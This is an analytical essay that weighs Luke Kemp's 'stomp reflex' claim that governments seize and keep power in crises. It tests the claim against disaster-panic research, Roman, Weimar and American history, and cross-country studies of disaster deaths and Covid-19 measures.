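# Luke Kemp's "stomp reflex": emergency powers and the governance of catastrophic risk

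## What Kemp argued about governments in a crisis

The "stomp reflex" is an alleged tendency of governments to respond to a crisis by strengthening those at the top of the state and curtailing the freedom, voice and agency of citizens. The name comes from Luke Kemp's *The 'Stomp Reflex'*, an essay on Covid-19 and the history of emergency rule that BBC Future published on 28 April 2021. Kemp was then a research associate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He argued that many governments were using the pandemic to widen their powers, that some of those powers would stay, and that by taking them governments risked making the disaster worse.

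### Emergency powers and the Covid-19 counts

An emergency power is an exceptional action that a state may take in a crisis and that ordinary law would not allow. Many constitutions give such powers to the executive, specify what they are and set a time limit. Often the executive must formally declare a state of emergency before using them, though not every country requires this. In the United States, a presidential declaration makes 136 existing statutory powers available. In Britain, as Counsel's *How a state of emergency became an emergency state* explains, the Civil Contingencies Act defines an emergency to include any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or to the environment of a place. That definition leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it.

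Kemp adds a category, "emergency responses", for exceptional laws that a legislature passes during a threat, or in reaction to one, without calling them emergency powers. A count of emergency declarations would miss these laws. His examples, all British, are two decades of counter-terrorism acts and the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill, which was before Parliament when he wrote. Such a law needs no declaration, so it remains in force after an emergency officially ends unless legislators gave it an expiry date.

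Kemp drew his evidence on the pandemic from three databases of government measures. In 2020, 124 countries declared a state of emergency in response to Covid-19. Thirty-two used their militaries or military ordinances to enforce the rules, 22 used drones to watch for rule-breakers, 28 censored the internet and 13 shut it down. At least 120 contact-tracing apps were in use across 71 states. In Angola, police enforcing a lockdown shot and killed several people.

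Kemp sets these figures against a longer rise in the number of countries under some form of emergency, from about 30 in 1978 to 70 by 1986. His next figure, 147 countries in 1996, counts every country that had a legal mechanism for declaring an emergency, whether or not it had declared one, so it isn't comparable with the earlier two. Unless the databases missed a great many cases, most of the world's roughly 195 governments sent out neither soldiers nor drones during the pandemic. A declaration of emergency may also be only the legal basis for a lockdown, a measure Kemp supports.

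### The definition and the four claims

Kemp writes that in an emergency "the knee-jerk reaction is always to stomp-down". He means that governments strengthen those at the top of state hierarchies and significantly curtail citizens' "freedoms, voice and agency", often harshly.

The thesis he builds on this definition contains four claims:

1. Reach: governments reach for power in crises.
2. Persistence: the powers outlast the crisis.
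3. Harm: the powers make the disaster worse.
4. Motive: elite fear and interest drive the response, not need.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A government could take emergency powers in every crisis and promptly give them up, or it could keep, for decades, a power that had saved lives.

Kemp does not state these four claims with equal force. He uses "always" in his claim about reach, so a few restrained governments would refute it. He is more careful about persistence, writing that what started as an exception "can frequently become the norm", which leaves room for powers that expire on time. He also grants that Roman dictators rarely abused their powers. On harm, he writes in one place that governments "risk making disasters worse" and in another that their overreach "tends to worsen disasters". He cites two statistical studies, one of natural disasters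 and one of Covid-19 measures. He hardly hedges about motive, calling the reflex "a power-grab" and writing that "it is built on ideology, not evidence". This is odd, since motive is probably the hardest of the four to establish.

### How the reflex would make a disaster worse

In Kemp's account, officials mistakenly expect frightened people to descend into chaos, so they withhold bad news and send troops or police where people need food and rescue. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) describes a case that fits his point about withholding bad news well. After the radiation leak at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of where the radiation would spread, on the grounds that they could provoke panic. Residents went without information they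 needed to protect themselves, and the government apologised that May.

Kemp argues that the state then makes "a trade-off of resilience for control". Officials who censor the public miss the warnings it could have given them. He gives the example of China, whose early suppression of information about the outbreak lost the world "crucial days and weeks". The state also loses capacity, because people can no longer organise help for each other, or are no longer allowed to. He has in mind the hackathons that produced cheap protective equipment early in the pandemic and the local groups that looked after vulnerable neighbours.

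Kemp argues that the same result can also occur without a mistaken belief, because two networks gain from surveillance. He calls them the "Stalker Complex". One consists of large technology companies that collect, use and sell personal data, a business that Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard calls "surveillance capitalism". The other consists of intelligence agencies, which had used the war on terror to build a global system of monitoring. The companies gain profit and the agencies gain control, whether or not the surveillance stops a terrorist or a virus. Kemp therefore argues that governments turn to surveillance in every disaster "not because it works" but because it benefits the Stalker Complex.

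Kemp's argument has a gap. He says that nobody knows how effective contact-tracing apps are, mainly for lack of data, but a government that tries an unproven tool in a pandemic may just be hoping that it works. A company can also profit from a measure without having brought it about, and Kemp names no Covid-19 measure that a company brought about for profit.

The idea has a forerunner in disaster sociology. Tierney (2003), in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests*, argued that false beliefs about public panic spread again after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they suited organisations that wanted a larger role in domestic crises. She named the information technology industry, the intelligence and defence establishment, and security think tanks. She also thought that these organisations were generally unfamiliar with the research on how people behave in disasters. On her account,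 ignorance and self-interest together spread the false beliefs. Kemp's essay presents the two alongside each other, but it matters a great deal which one explains officials' behaviour, because training could correct officials who honestly expect panic but would do nothing about those who profit from the expectation.

Some evidence also suggests that emergency powers are not purely a power grab. Anderson's *Scenes of emergency* traced the making of British emergency law through 1920, 1964 and 1973 and found a "double concern" in it, half of which was that the state might go too far.

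### The research on panic and elite panic

The claim that the public seldom panics has a long history. Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006) recount in *Metaphors Matter* that US federal agencies began paying for disaster research in the late 1940s and early 1950s to find out whether people would panic after a nuclear attack. By the 1960s the researchers had concluded that panic was not a problem in disasters. People helped one another and did much of the search and rescue themselves.

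Kemp's source is Lee Clarke's *Panic* (2002), a sociologist's short review of disasters in which one might have expected panic. In 1977 a fire at a Kentucky supper club killed 165 people. Most of the guests in the main room lined up calmly at two side exits, and Clarke thinks more of them would have lived if they had felt the urgency sooner. Eleven people died in a crush at a Cincinnati concert in 1979. Those nearest to the fallen formed a cordon to protect them, but the crowd behind did not know what had happened and kept pushing. Clarke also quotes E. L. Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, who could recall only "a very few marginal instances" of panic in nearly 700 field studies.

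This fieldwork is extensive, but it does not measure how often people panic. Clarke concedes that without a full survey of disasters there is no statistical evidence that panic is rare, and he accepts that real cases of uncontrolled flight occur. The conclusion also depends heavily on how panic is defined. When smoke reached the guests at the supper club, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables. Clarke does not count this as panic, because they did not attack one another or shove weaker people aside, but an official on the scene might well have called it that.

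The latest review, Aguirre's *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (2025), agrees that panic flight rarely occurs in disasters. But it finds too few rigorous comparative studies and five different meanings of "panic" in the literature, from a psychiatric attack to the diffuse anxiety of a whole society. The ambiguity matters for Covid-19. *The manifestation and causes of public panic in the early stage*, on the outbreak in China, describes a growing sense of panic, some of it directed at people from Wuhan who might carry the virus. Studies of burning buildings can neither confirm nor rule out that kind of fear and suspicion spreading through a country. Social Science Space's book extract *Looking at Emergencies and Disasters During COVID* (2020) notes that most disaster research concerns fires, floods, earthquakes and attacks, whereas the pandemic consisted of many incidents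 over months and across the world, but it still finds important similarities.

The evidence for elite panic is weaker. The term means overreaction by officials and other powerful people, often because they fear that the public will panic. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that elites fear panic, cause it, and panic themselves. Kemp adopts all three claims. Clarke and Chess based their argument on examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and describe it as "evocative, not definitive".

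Researchers have studied Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, more closely than any other case. Tierney and colleagues analysed coverage from 29 August to 11 September in the city's own paper, the *Times-Picayune*, and two national ones, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. They found that reporters framed events first as "civil unrest" and then as a "war zone". Louisiana's governor initially made search and rescue the top priority, but within three days of the storm she and the mayor had ordered public safety officers to pursue lawbreakers instead. Reports of multiple murders and child rape in the Superdome, the stadium where thousands had taken shelter, later proved groundless.

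The episode appears to show all of Kemp's first route in a single week: officials believed something false, they turned from rescue to force, and people were left in the water. Tierney and colleagues conclude that the order directly affected stranded people's chances of survival, but they did not estimate how many died because of it, and they call their observations preliminary. Kemp's word "power-grab" fits the episode rather badly, because the governor and the mayor seem to have believed what they read.

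The evidence supports the sociologists more clearly on violence than on looting. Tierney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had solid data on how much looting took place, and that mass looting did follow Hurricane Hugo on the island of St Croix in 1989. Frailing and Harper (2010), in *School Kids and Oil Rigs*, used burglary as a stand-in for looting and found significantly higher rates around Katrina than around the storms that hit New Orleans in 1947 and 1965. However, burglary was already higher in the month before Katrina, so part of the difference reflects conditions in the city before the flood. On violence, Brezina and Kaufman (2008), in *What Really Happened in New Orleans*, surveyed evacuees and found that most had not been threatened, even among those who stayed through the storm and spent time in the Superdome, in the convention center or on the street.

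One case cannot show that belief in panic generally leads officials to use force. Alkalai Tavori and colleagues searched for evidence of that link and found 21 sources, 13 of them theoretical or conceptual. They conclude that such beliefs significantly influence emergency response. But they included only sources that described an influence, so their review was very unlikely to find evidence against one. They also excluded work on politicians and senior administrators not directly involved in the response, the people Kemp mostly writes about.

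Only one of the 21, *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (Drury, Novelli and Stott, 2013), compared what people believe with the response they prefer. Its survey covered 448 people in Britain, including 115 police officers and 120 football stewards. Respondents who thought that crowds behave badly in emergencies tended to favour coercion and expert control, while those who thought crowds resilient tended to favour relying on the public. Kemp's mechanism depends on this pattern. However, the police, on average, neither agreed nor disagreed that crowds panic, while the stewards, students and general public agreed. The Psychologist also pointed out that questionnaire answers may not match decisions in a real emergency.

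### Lockdowns and "Emergency Emancipation"

Kemp writes that lockdowns saved millions of lives and that he is not arguing against "swift, dramatic and often beneficial actions". He objects to greater surveillance, stronger security forces and wider executive powers. He thinks lockdowns and travel bans can be open and democratic, and most publics supported them. He cites a study in which nearly half of the fall in transmission came from people changing their behaviour before their governments ordered them to.

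This makes the position more reasonable, but the definition harder to use. A lockdown is ordered from the top and curtails freedom more than almost any other peacetime measure, so it appears to fit the definition of a stomp. Kemp exempts it because a government can adopt it with public consent and under oversight. But he gives no test for telling a democratic restriction from a reflexive one, so it is easy to call a measure democratic because it worked or a stomp because it failed.

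Kemp calls his alternative "Emergency Emancipation", by which he means responses to disaster that draw on citizens' altruism, increase oversight of government and protect personal liberty. Taiwan is his model. His one institutional proposal is a rapid-response deliberative jury, a panel of citizens who would weigh the evidence and decide on pandemic measures. He points to the political scientist Hélène Landemore, who has argued that such bodies are more democratic and already have a promising record. Kemp presents the jury as a question and a possible first step. He does not say who would convene it, whether its decisions would bind ministers, or how it would act quickly enough in an outbreak, when he himself says days matter.

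Kemp ends the essay with the threats of the coming century, listing climate change, cyberwarfare and bioengineered pandemics. He does not mention risks from advanced AI, and AI comes up only once, as a tool of state surveillance in China and elsewhere. He also does not mention Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose proposals for preventing catastrophe through surveillance he and Carla Zoe Cremer later criticised.

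## Historical cases: Rome, Weimar Germany and the United States

Kemp takes much of his evidence for his claims about the reach and persistence of emergency powers from history, but he covers it briefly, with one paragraph on Rome and two sentences on Germany. Each case raises the questions of whether the limits on the powers held and whether the powers caused what followed. The second question is harder to answer because states usually turn to emergency powers when they are already in trouble.

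### The Roman dictatorship

A Roman dictator had full command of the army and outranked the consuls, the two elected magistrates who normally led the state. But according to Kemp, the Senate kept control of the budget, the term ran for at most six months, and Romans pressed dictators hard to finish their task and retire. He counts 95 appointments in about 300 years, with very little abuse.

Not all of the 95 dictatorships were responses to emergencies. Rome named many of these dictators to hold elections while the consuls were away, and a few to perform a religious ritual. Evidence about the earliest ones comes mainly from historians such as Livy, who wrote centuries later. Even so, the sources record no dictator of this period who used the office to take over the state. The time limit worked for roughly three centuries, which counts against any strong version of the persistence claim.

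Rome appointed its last dictator of the old kind in 202 BC. Sulla revived the office 120 years later, when he had just won a civil war. He had already marched on Rome with his legions once, as consul. The law that made him dictator set no time limit. Julius Caesar took the title in 49 BC after invading Italy with his own army. He held it at first for a few days, later for a year, then for ten, and in 44 BC for life.

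Kemp writes that misuse of the dictatorship "marked" the descent into Empire, which is probably more accurate than saying it caused the descent. Sulla and Caesar took control of Rome with soldiers loyal to them, and the title of dictator gave that control a legal form. After Caesar's murder, Mark Antony abolished the office by law. Augustus, the first emperor, refused the dictatorship and ruled through other powers.

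In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction, Cremer and Kemp (2024) go further and write that the fall of the Republic was "underpinned by the normalisation of emergency powers". The dictatorship is poor evidence for that, because it had gone unused for 120 years. The Senate's "final decree" would have been better evidence. From 121 BC the Senate used it to urge the consuls to defend the state by whatever means they thought necessary. It had no expiry date, and consuls relied on it to kill political opponents without trial.

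### Article 48 and the end of the Weimar Republic

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take the measures he judged necessary when public order was seriously endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and the privacy of the home. But he had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, immediately and withdraw any measure it rejected.

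Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 on 136 occasions, often against uprisings and the economic chaos of 1923. The Republic survived these crises and parliamentary government resumed. If the Republic had lasted, historians might now cite the article as an emergency power that saved a democracy.

The limit failed in July 1930. The Reichstag rejected a budget that Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had imposed by decree. Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg, then dissolved the Reichstag, as the constitution also allowed, and reissued the decree. From then on, deputies who voted down a decree risked an early election. In that year's election, the Nazis became the second-largest party. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty decrees. That July, Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest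 German state.

Kemp writes that the Third Reich's emergency began when Hitler invoked Article 48, but the constitution gave that power only to the president, so Hitler needed Hindenburg's agreement. Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree at the request of Hitler's cabinet on 28 February 1933, the day after the parliament building burned. The decree suspended basic rights, allowed the central government to take over the states, and had no end date. The police used it to arrest thousands of Communists.

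The Enabling Act of March 1933 let the cabinet make laws without parliament. It did not rest on Article 48 and needed a two-thirds majority in the Reichstag, which Hitler got with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the hall. The Act had a sunset clause, under which it would expire in 1937 unless renewed. By then the Reichstag contained only Nazis and non-party deputies who sat as their guests, and it voted for renewal.

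The Weimar case comes closest of all Kemp's cases to showing that an emergency power caused the outcome. The February decree allowed the arrests that helped pass the March Act, and three years of rule by decree had already sidelined parliament. But Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor through his ordinary power of appointment, and Hitler led the largest party. Rule by decree was also partly a symptom of deadlock, since parliament had no stable majority that could govern after 1930.

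### American surveillance after 2001

Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kemp treats it as an example of the "Legislative Model", in which a parliament itself adopts the exceptional powers. He sees a risk that the legislature becomes complicit and normalises the powers. The Act's early history supports this concern better than anything he mentions. Congress had set sixteen of the Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

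Section 215, one of the two that kept an expiry date, let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism case. The National Security Agency (NSA), with the approval of a secret court, used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it, and a month later Congress ended bulk collection. The NSA gave up the narrower replacement in 2019. Section 215 itself expired in March 2020, after 18 years, when the two houses failed to agree on a renewal, although investigators may still use it in cases that began before then.

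Cremer and Kemp write that the Patriot Act's provisions underpin today's surveillance network, most notably through the PRISM programme, but PRISM operates under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. This collection also includes what Americans say to them. Congress renewed section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The last renewal tightened the rules for searching the data for Americans, widened the range of companies that must cooperate, and set the section to expire in April 2026. Surveillance can continue after such a deadline, because yearly certifications already approved by the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court remain valid until they run out.

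Kemp says there is "surprisingly little evidence" that mass surveillance works against terrorists. Official findings on the phone records programme support him. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome. It found one instance in which the records arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a man who had sent money to a Somali militant group.

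The same board found section 702 more useful. In 2014 it concluded that the programme had helped to uncover plots the government had not known about, and that over a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it. In 2023 it again judged the programme valuable, though a majority of its members wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' data. These findings rest partly on classified cases that outsiders cannot check. Surveillance under section 702 is also aimed at individual targets, so it may not be "mass" surveillance in Kemp's sense. Still, Congress ended the programme that reviewers thought nearly useless and kept the one they thought useful, which is hard to reconcile with Kemp's account of the Stalker Complex.

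### National emergencies and the tariff rulings

In 1973 a Senate committee found four national emergencies still in effect, the oldest being Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 bank emergency. Little writes on History.com that Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and required later ones to be renewed every year. Kemp does not mention this rollback.

The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* explains how the Act's three safeguards failed. Emergencies end unless the president renews them, but renewal takes only a signature, and some emergencies have been renewed for decades. The Act also allowed Congress to end an emergency without the president's consent, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled this kind of legislative veto unconstitutional, so Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency if the president objects. Finally, the Act required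 Congress to consider a vote on each emergency every six months, which Congress failed to do for more than 40 years.

Kemp counted 32 active US emergencies in February 2020. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, and presidents had issued or renewed at least 47 of these within the previous year. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 50 in force, of which Donald Trump declared 16. In September 2026, Trump also extended the emergency that George W. Bush had declared three days after the 9/11 attacks (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

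These totals are a weaker measure of Americans' freedom than they appear, because most of the emergencies exist to unlock the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents use to impose sanctions on foreign governments and individuals. An emergency over Belarus, for example, has very little effect on Americans' freedom, voice or agency. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not involve IEEPA, all of them responses to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. She finds "surprisingly little abuse" in that period, although she wants much tighter limits on the president.

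The use of emergency powers changed in 2019, when Trump declared an emergency to build a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Joe Biden then used the Covid-19 emergency to try to cancel student debt. In 2025 Trump declared nine emergencies in eight months. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) calculates that Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside IEEPA in one year as any predecessor had in a whole presidency. His data include any order that contains the word "emergency", so they count some orders that use the word only as rhetoric. His best example is the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office. Trump cited a shortage of energy, yet his administration went on to obstruct new wind farms.

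This pattern is consistent with Kemp's claim about motive but fits less well with his metaphor. A reflex is a response to a stimulus, whereas here the president seems to have wanted the power first and named the crisis afterwards. Justice Robert Jackson warned of this in 1952, when he wrote that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

Courts have blocked some of Trump's measures. In 2025 he used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, on the grounds that trade deficits were an emergency. The Court of International Trade ruled against him that May, and a federal appeals court did the same in August. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down because, as Diamond explains, they exceeded the authority Congress had delegated. Lower courts blocked other measures, including a deployment of the National Guard in Oregon.

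The tariff ruling ended the tariffs but not the emergency, which Trump renewed in March 2026. Courts often treat the declaration of an emergency as a political matter they cannot review. Diamond notes that nearly 100 statutory powers require only a declaration, which leaves judges little to assess. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin describe many such powers as "near-blank checks".

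### Nuclear weapons

Cremer and Kemp add a case that bears more directly on human extinction. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress or anyone else. They cite Elaine Scarry of Harvard, who calls this a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argues that it violates the constitution and the deliberative nature of democracy. They also write that the threat of nuclear war was used to justify unprecedented secrecy in the military and the intelligence agencies. They think this secrecy weakened democratic control and did little to stop the weapons from spreading.

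Harry Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself after the bombing of Nagasaki, partly to keep it from the generals. In the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use them if they could not reach him. This history complicates the story of sole authority, because for much of that time the practical alternative to the president making the decision was several officers making it, not Congress.

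The case also does not really test whether emergency powers outlast the crisis that prompted them, because the power and the danger have both lasted for some eighty years. Anyone planning for extinction risks should worry that such a threat may never end, because a time limit tied to the end of the crisis would then never take effect.

Cremer and Kemp conclude that the nuclear reforms made the United States less democratic but "not necessarily a safer one". They do not compare this arrangement with one in which more people must agree to a launch. Supporters of sole authority say that a president may have only minutes before incoming missiles land. Critics reply that deciding so quickly makes a false alarm more dangerous.

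### The ratchet dispute and the missing cases

The economist Robert Higgs gave the persistence claim its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He described a ratchet effect, in which government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never all the way back, because officials and interest groups defend what they have gained and the public gets used to a larger government. His evidence is mostly American economic policy in the two world wars and the Depression. He also describes an exception, the depression of the 1890s, when leaders who believed in small government declined to expand it, so even on his account a crisis does not automatically produce a grab for power.

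The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule deny that any general ratchet exists for civil liberties. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they argue that its proponents have not explained why officials and voters who can expand a power in a crisis could not cut it back later. The history of American free speech supports them, since the government jailed critics of the First World War and the law now protects such speech far more strongly. Some of their disagreement with Higgs arises because he measures the state's economic authority, which could grow while the protection of speech also grew. Michael McConnell's view is closer to Higgs's. In City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, he says the era of executive power that began in 2001 has "only expanded", though the end of section 215 and the tariff ruling count against the word "only". All of this is consistent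 with Kemp's claim that exceptions "can frequently become the norm".

Other scholars argue that lasting change is not always an abuse. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos restate their argument for "Emergency Powers for Good". They would let courts in stable democracies uphold an emergency measure that transforms policy if it has broad cross-party support and does not disproportionately burden vulnerable groups. They would keep time limits and existing constitutional constraints. George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes their test, while Trump's border wall and Biden's debt relief fail it.

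Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, answer that crises create consensus, because fear rallies the public and silences opponents, and that a transformative measure lasts longer than the public mood that produced it. They also call the test malleable, since the Senate had voted down a bailout of the carmakers before Bush went ahead with one. Chachko and Linos reply that their non-discrimination rule and time limits guard against a consensus produced by fear. The rule would protect minorities, but the time limits are a weaker answer because a court that can let a decree expire still cannot easily undo an industry's rescue or a new system of transfers between countries.

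Famous cases cannot settle the matter for either side, because people remember Weimar for ending in dictatorship and forget the emergencies that ended quietly. The Brennan Center's list of 91 declarations includes many of these. The emergency after Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks, Barack Obama never renewed the one he declared for swine flu in 2009, and Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023. About 44 of the declarations have not been renewed recently, and most of those have been revoked or have lapsed.

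Some of the emergencies that ended were later declared again. Biden ended the southern border emergency in 2021, and Trump reinstated it in 2025. An emergency over the electricity grid, declared in 2020, lapsed without renewal, and Trump declared another in August 2026, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). Even so, a count of active emergencies, like Kemp's 32, leaves out every one that ended. The full list of declared emergencies includes those but omits crises in which a government took no new powers. A test of whether governments always take new powers in a crisis would have to include such cases.

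## Cross-country studies of disasters and Covid-19

Cross-country data are a fairer test of Kemp's claims than Rome or Weimar because they are less skewed towards famous cases. However, they are better at showing correlation than causation.

### Constitutional powers and deaths in natural disasters

Kemp's main statistical evidence for the harm claim comes from the economists Christian Bjørnskov of Aarhus University and Stefan Voigt of the University of Hamburg. In *Emergencies* (2021), they asked whether natural disasters kill more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency powers. They used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Each observation is one country in one year with at least one disaster that affected a thousandth of the population or more.

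Their index scores six features of a constitution's emergency rules from 0 to 1. Three make up a "cost" score, which measures how easily a government can declare a state of emergency: who may declare it, who must approve it, and what grounds justify it. The other three make up a "benefit" score, which measures the powers the executive gains: to dissolve parliament, to suspend basic rights, and to seize property and censor the media. The model predicts the logarithm of the number of deaths, controlling for the number of people affected, the previous year's deaths, population, area, latitude, national income, trade, government spending, the price of capital goods, federalism, type of regime, legal tradition, region and year.

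The benefit score has a coefficient of 0.807, which implies that a constitution granting all of these powers would be associated with about 2.2 times as many deaths as one granting none. Few constitutions are at either extreme, so a more realistic comparison is a rise of one standard deviation (0.18 on the scale), which is associated with about 16% more deaths, with a margin of error from roughly 4% to 29%. The power to suspend rights accounts for most of the link. The overall cost score has no clear link with deaths.

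The index measures the powers written into constitutions, not the powers governments used. Cremer and Kemp nevertheless describe the study as one of emergency provisions in use, and Kemp's essay does much the same. The difference matters because Bjørnskov and Voigt also tested whether declaring an emergency changed the result and found no significant difference. If governments were killing people by using emergency powers, one would expect the extra deaths mainly after a declaration. Some governments may use the powers without declaring an emergency, and the estimates for declarations are imprecise, but the finding is still a problem for Kemp's argument.

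Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect more deaths where executives had more power. In a later version of their paper, *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (2024), they say the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also suggest that a strong executive may hinder private relief, which is close to Kemp's mechanism. In their data, a higher benefit score goes with more civil conflict, which fits the pretext explanation, but their evidence on human rights does not fit it. They write that serious disasters lead to more repression where the executive has more to gain, but the estimates they print are close to zero and not statistically significant.

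Weak institutions could explain the deaths instead. The model mostly compares different countries, because constitutions seldom change and it has no country fixed effects, which would remove every stable difference between countries. A country that lets its president suspend basic rights may also have corrupt building inspectors and poor hospitals, and controls for income and regime type only partly capture these. PRIO's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* reports that capable institutions, democracy and peace all reduce flood deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt did check that disaster-prone countries do not write more generous emergency powers into their constitutions, but this check does not address weak institutions.

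The control for severity also looks weak. In the main model, doubling the number of people affected is associated with only about 6% more deaths, so the number affected is probably a poor guide to how dangerous a disaster was. The study gives the harm claim some support, but much less than Kemp's phrase "the higher the body count" implies.

### The ranking of Covid-19 measures

Kemp's second statistical source, *Ranking the effectiveness of worldwide COVID-19 government interventions* (Haug, Geyrhofer, Londei and colleagues, 2020), covers 6,068 interventions in 79 territories (countries and US states) in March and April 2020. Haug and colleagues used four statistical methods to estimate how much each kind of measure lowered the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. They then ranked 46 kinds of measure, first by how many of the methods showed a significant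 effect.

According to Kemp, police and army interventions, surveillance and the activation of an emergency response were in the "bottom seven of 20 surveyed measures". Activating an emergency response ranks 14th and police and army interventions rank 17th, but surveillance is not among the 20. It is near the bottom of the full list of 46, where it seems to mean monitoring disease rather than people. The label "Activate or establish emergency response" is also broader than a legal state of emergency.

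More importantly, these 20 measures did better than the other 26 kinds. Haug and colleagues listed them separately because at least three of the four methods found that they reduced transmission. So 17th place is evidence that police and army interventions helped. One method estimated that they lowered the reproduction number by 0.09, and another by 0.16.

A low score cannot define a stomp either, because Kemp supports national lockdowns, which scored 25 out of 100 for average effect. That was below activating an emergency response (29) and barely above police and army interventions (23). Haug and colleagues explain that governments had often closed schools, shops and borders before they announced a lockdown, so the lockdown itself added little.

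The same problem affects the whole ranking. If a government closes schools, bans gatherings and sends out the police in the same week, it is very hard to tell how much each measure contributed to the fall in infections. Comparing countries that chose a different mix can help, but most governments did similar things within a few weeks of each other. Policing is especially difficult to assess because police were often enforcing the other measures, so it is unclear what their separate effect would mean.

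A Johns Hopkins review of the study adds that the four methods have a similar structure, so their agreement is weaker evidence. It also notes that the estimates rely on reported cases, so measures that find more cases, such as testing and contact tracing, can appear to spread the virus. The reviewers call the study suggestive, not definitive.

One result from the study by Haug and colleagues fits Kemp's "Emergency Emancipation" better than the result he cites. Public communication scored 48, and advising people to keep their distance did almost as much as ordering them to. Another result counts against it, because measures tended to work better in countries with lower scores for political accountability. The researchers think this may reflect the early success of some Asian governments with authoritarian tendencies, several of which relied heavily on personal data and police sanctions.

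### Contact-tracing apps and Taiwan

Kemp wrote that nobody knew how effective contact-tracing apps were. Two weeks later, in May 2021, Chris Wymant and colleagues published two estimates in *Nature* of the cases averted by the NHS Covid-19 app, which about 16.5 million people in England and Wales used regularly. A model based on the app's notifications suggested that it averted about 284,000 cases in its first three months, to the end of 2020. A comparison of similar areas with higher and lower uptake suggested about 594,000. Keen users may have been more careful in other ways, which would inflate the second estimate, but even the lower bound of the first is 108,000.

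The app worked without surveillance in Kemp's sense. Each phone used Bluetooth to log which other phones had been nearby, and the log stayed on the phone. Apple and Google had designed this system, and their restrictions contributed to the failure of an earlier British app that would have stored contacts centrally. Two of the largest technology companies thus limited what a government could collect, which does not fit the "Stalker Complex" well. Singapore's app fits Kemp's fears much better, because the government had promised to use its data only for contact tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations.

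Taiwan, which Kemp held up as a model, had recorded ten Covid-19 deaths when he wrote. By the spring of 2023 it had recorded more than 17,000, most of them after the Omicron variant arrived in 2022 and the government stopped trying to eliminate the virus. Taiwan remains a relative success, with less than a third as many deaths per head as Britain or the United States.

The way Taiwan succeeded is a bigger problem for Kemp's argument. He credits an alert official, an online discussion board and civilian programmers, but does not mention the "electronic fence", which used mobile network signals to check that people in quarantine stayed at home. If a phone left the area or went dead, officials or police followed up, and breaking quarantine could bring a heavy fine. In February 2020 Taiwan also passed a special act that let the head of its epidemic command centre take whatever measures he considered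 necessary, which is an "emergency response" by Kemp's own definition.

Taiwan tracked only people in quarantine, and only for a limited period. It also closed its borders early, and one country's experience is not enough to determine how much each measure contributed. Taiwan's record may show that surveillance with clear limits can coexist with public trust, but it does not show that a government can control an outbreak without surveillance.

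### Which governments declared an emergency

The pandemic is also a good test of the reach claim, because it hit almost every country within a few months. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, found that 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over Covid-19 by 10 May 2020. *The architecture of emergency constitutions* puts the figure for the whole pandemic at 125 or more. Up to 70 governments therefore never declared one, which is hard to reconcile with Kemp's "always", although some of them took emergency powers without a declaration. India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament, and Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments with strong decree powers were less likely to declare an emergency, probably because they had less need to.

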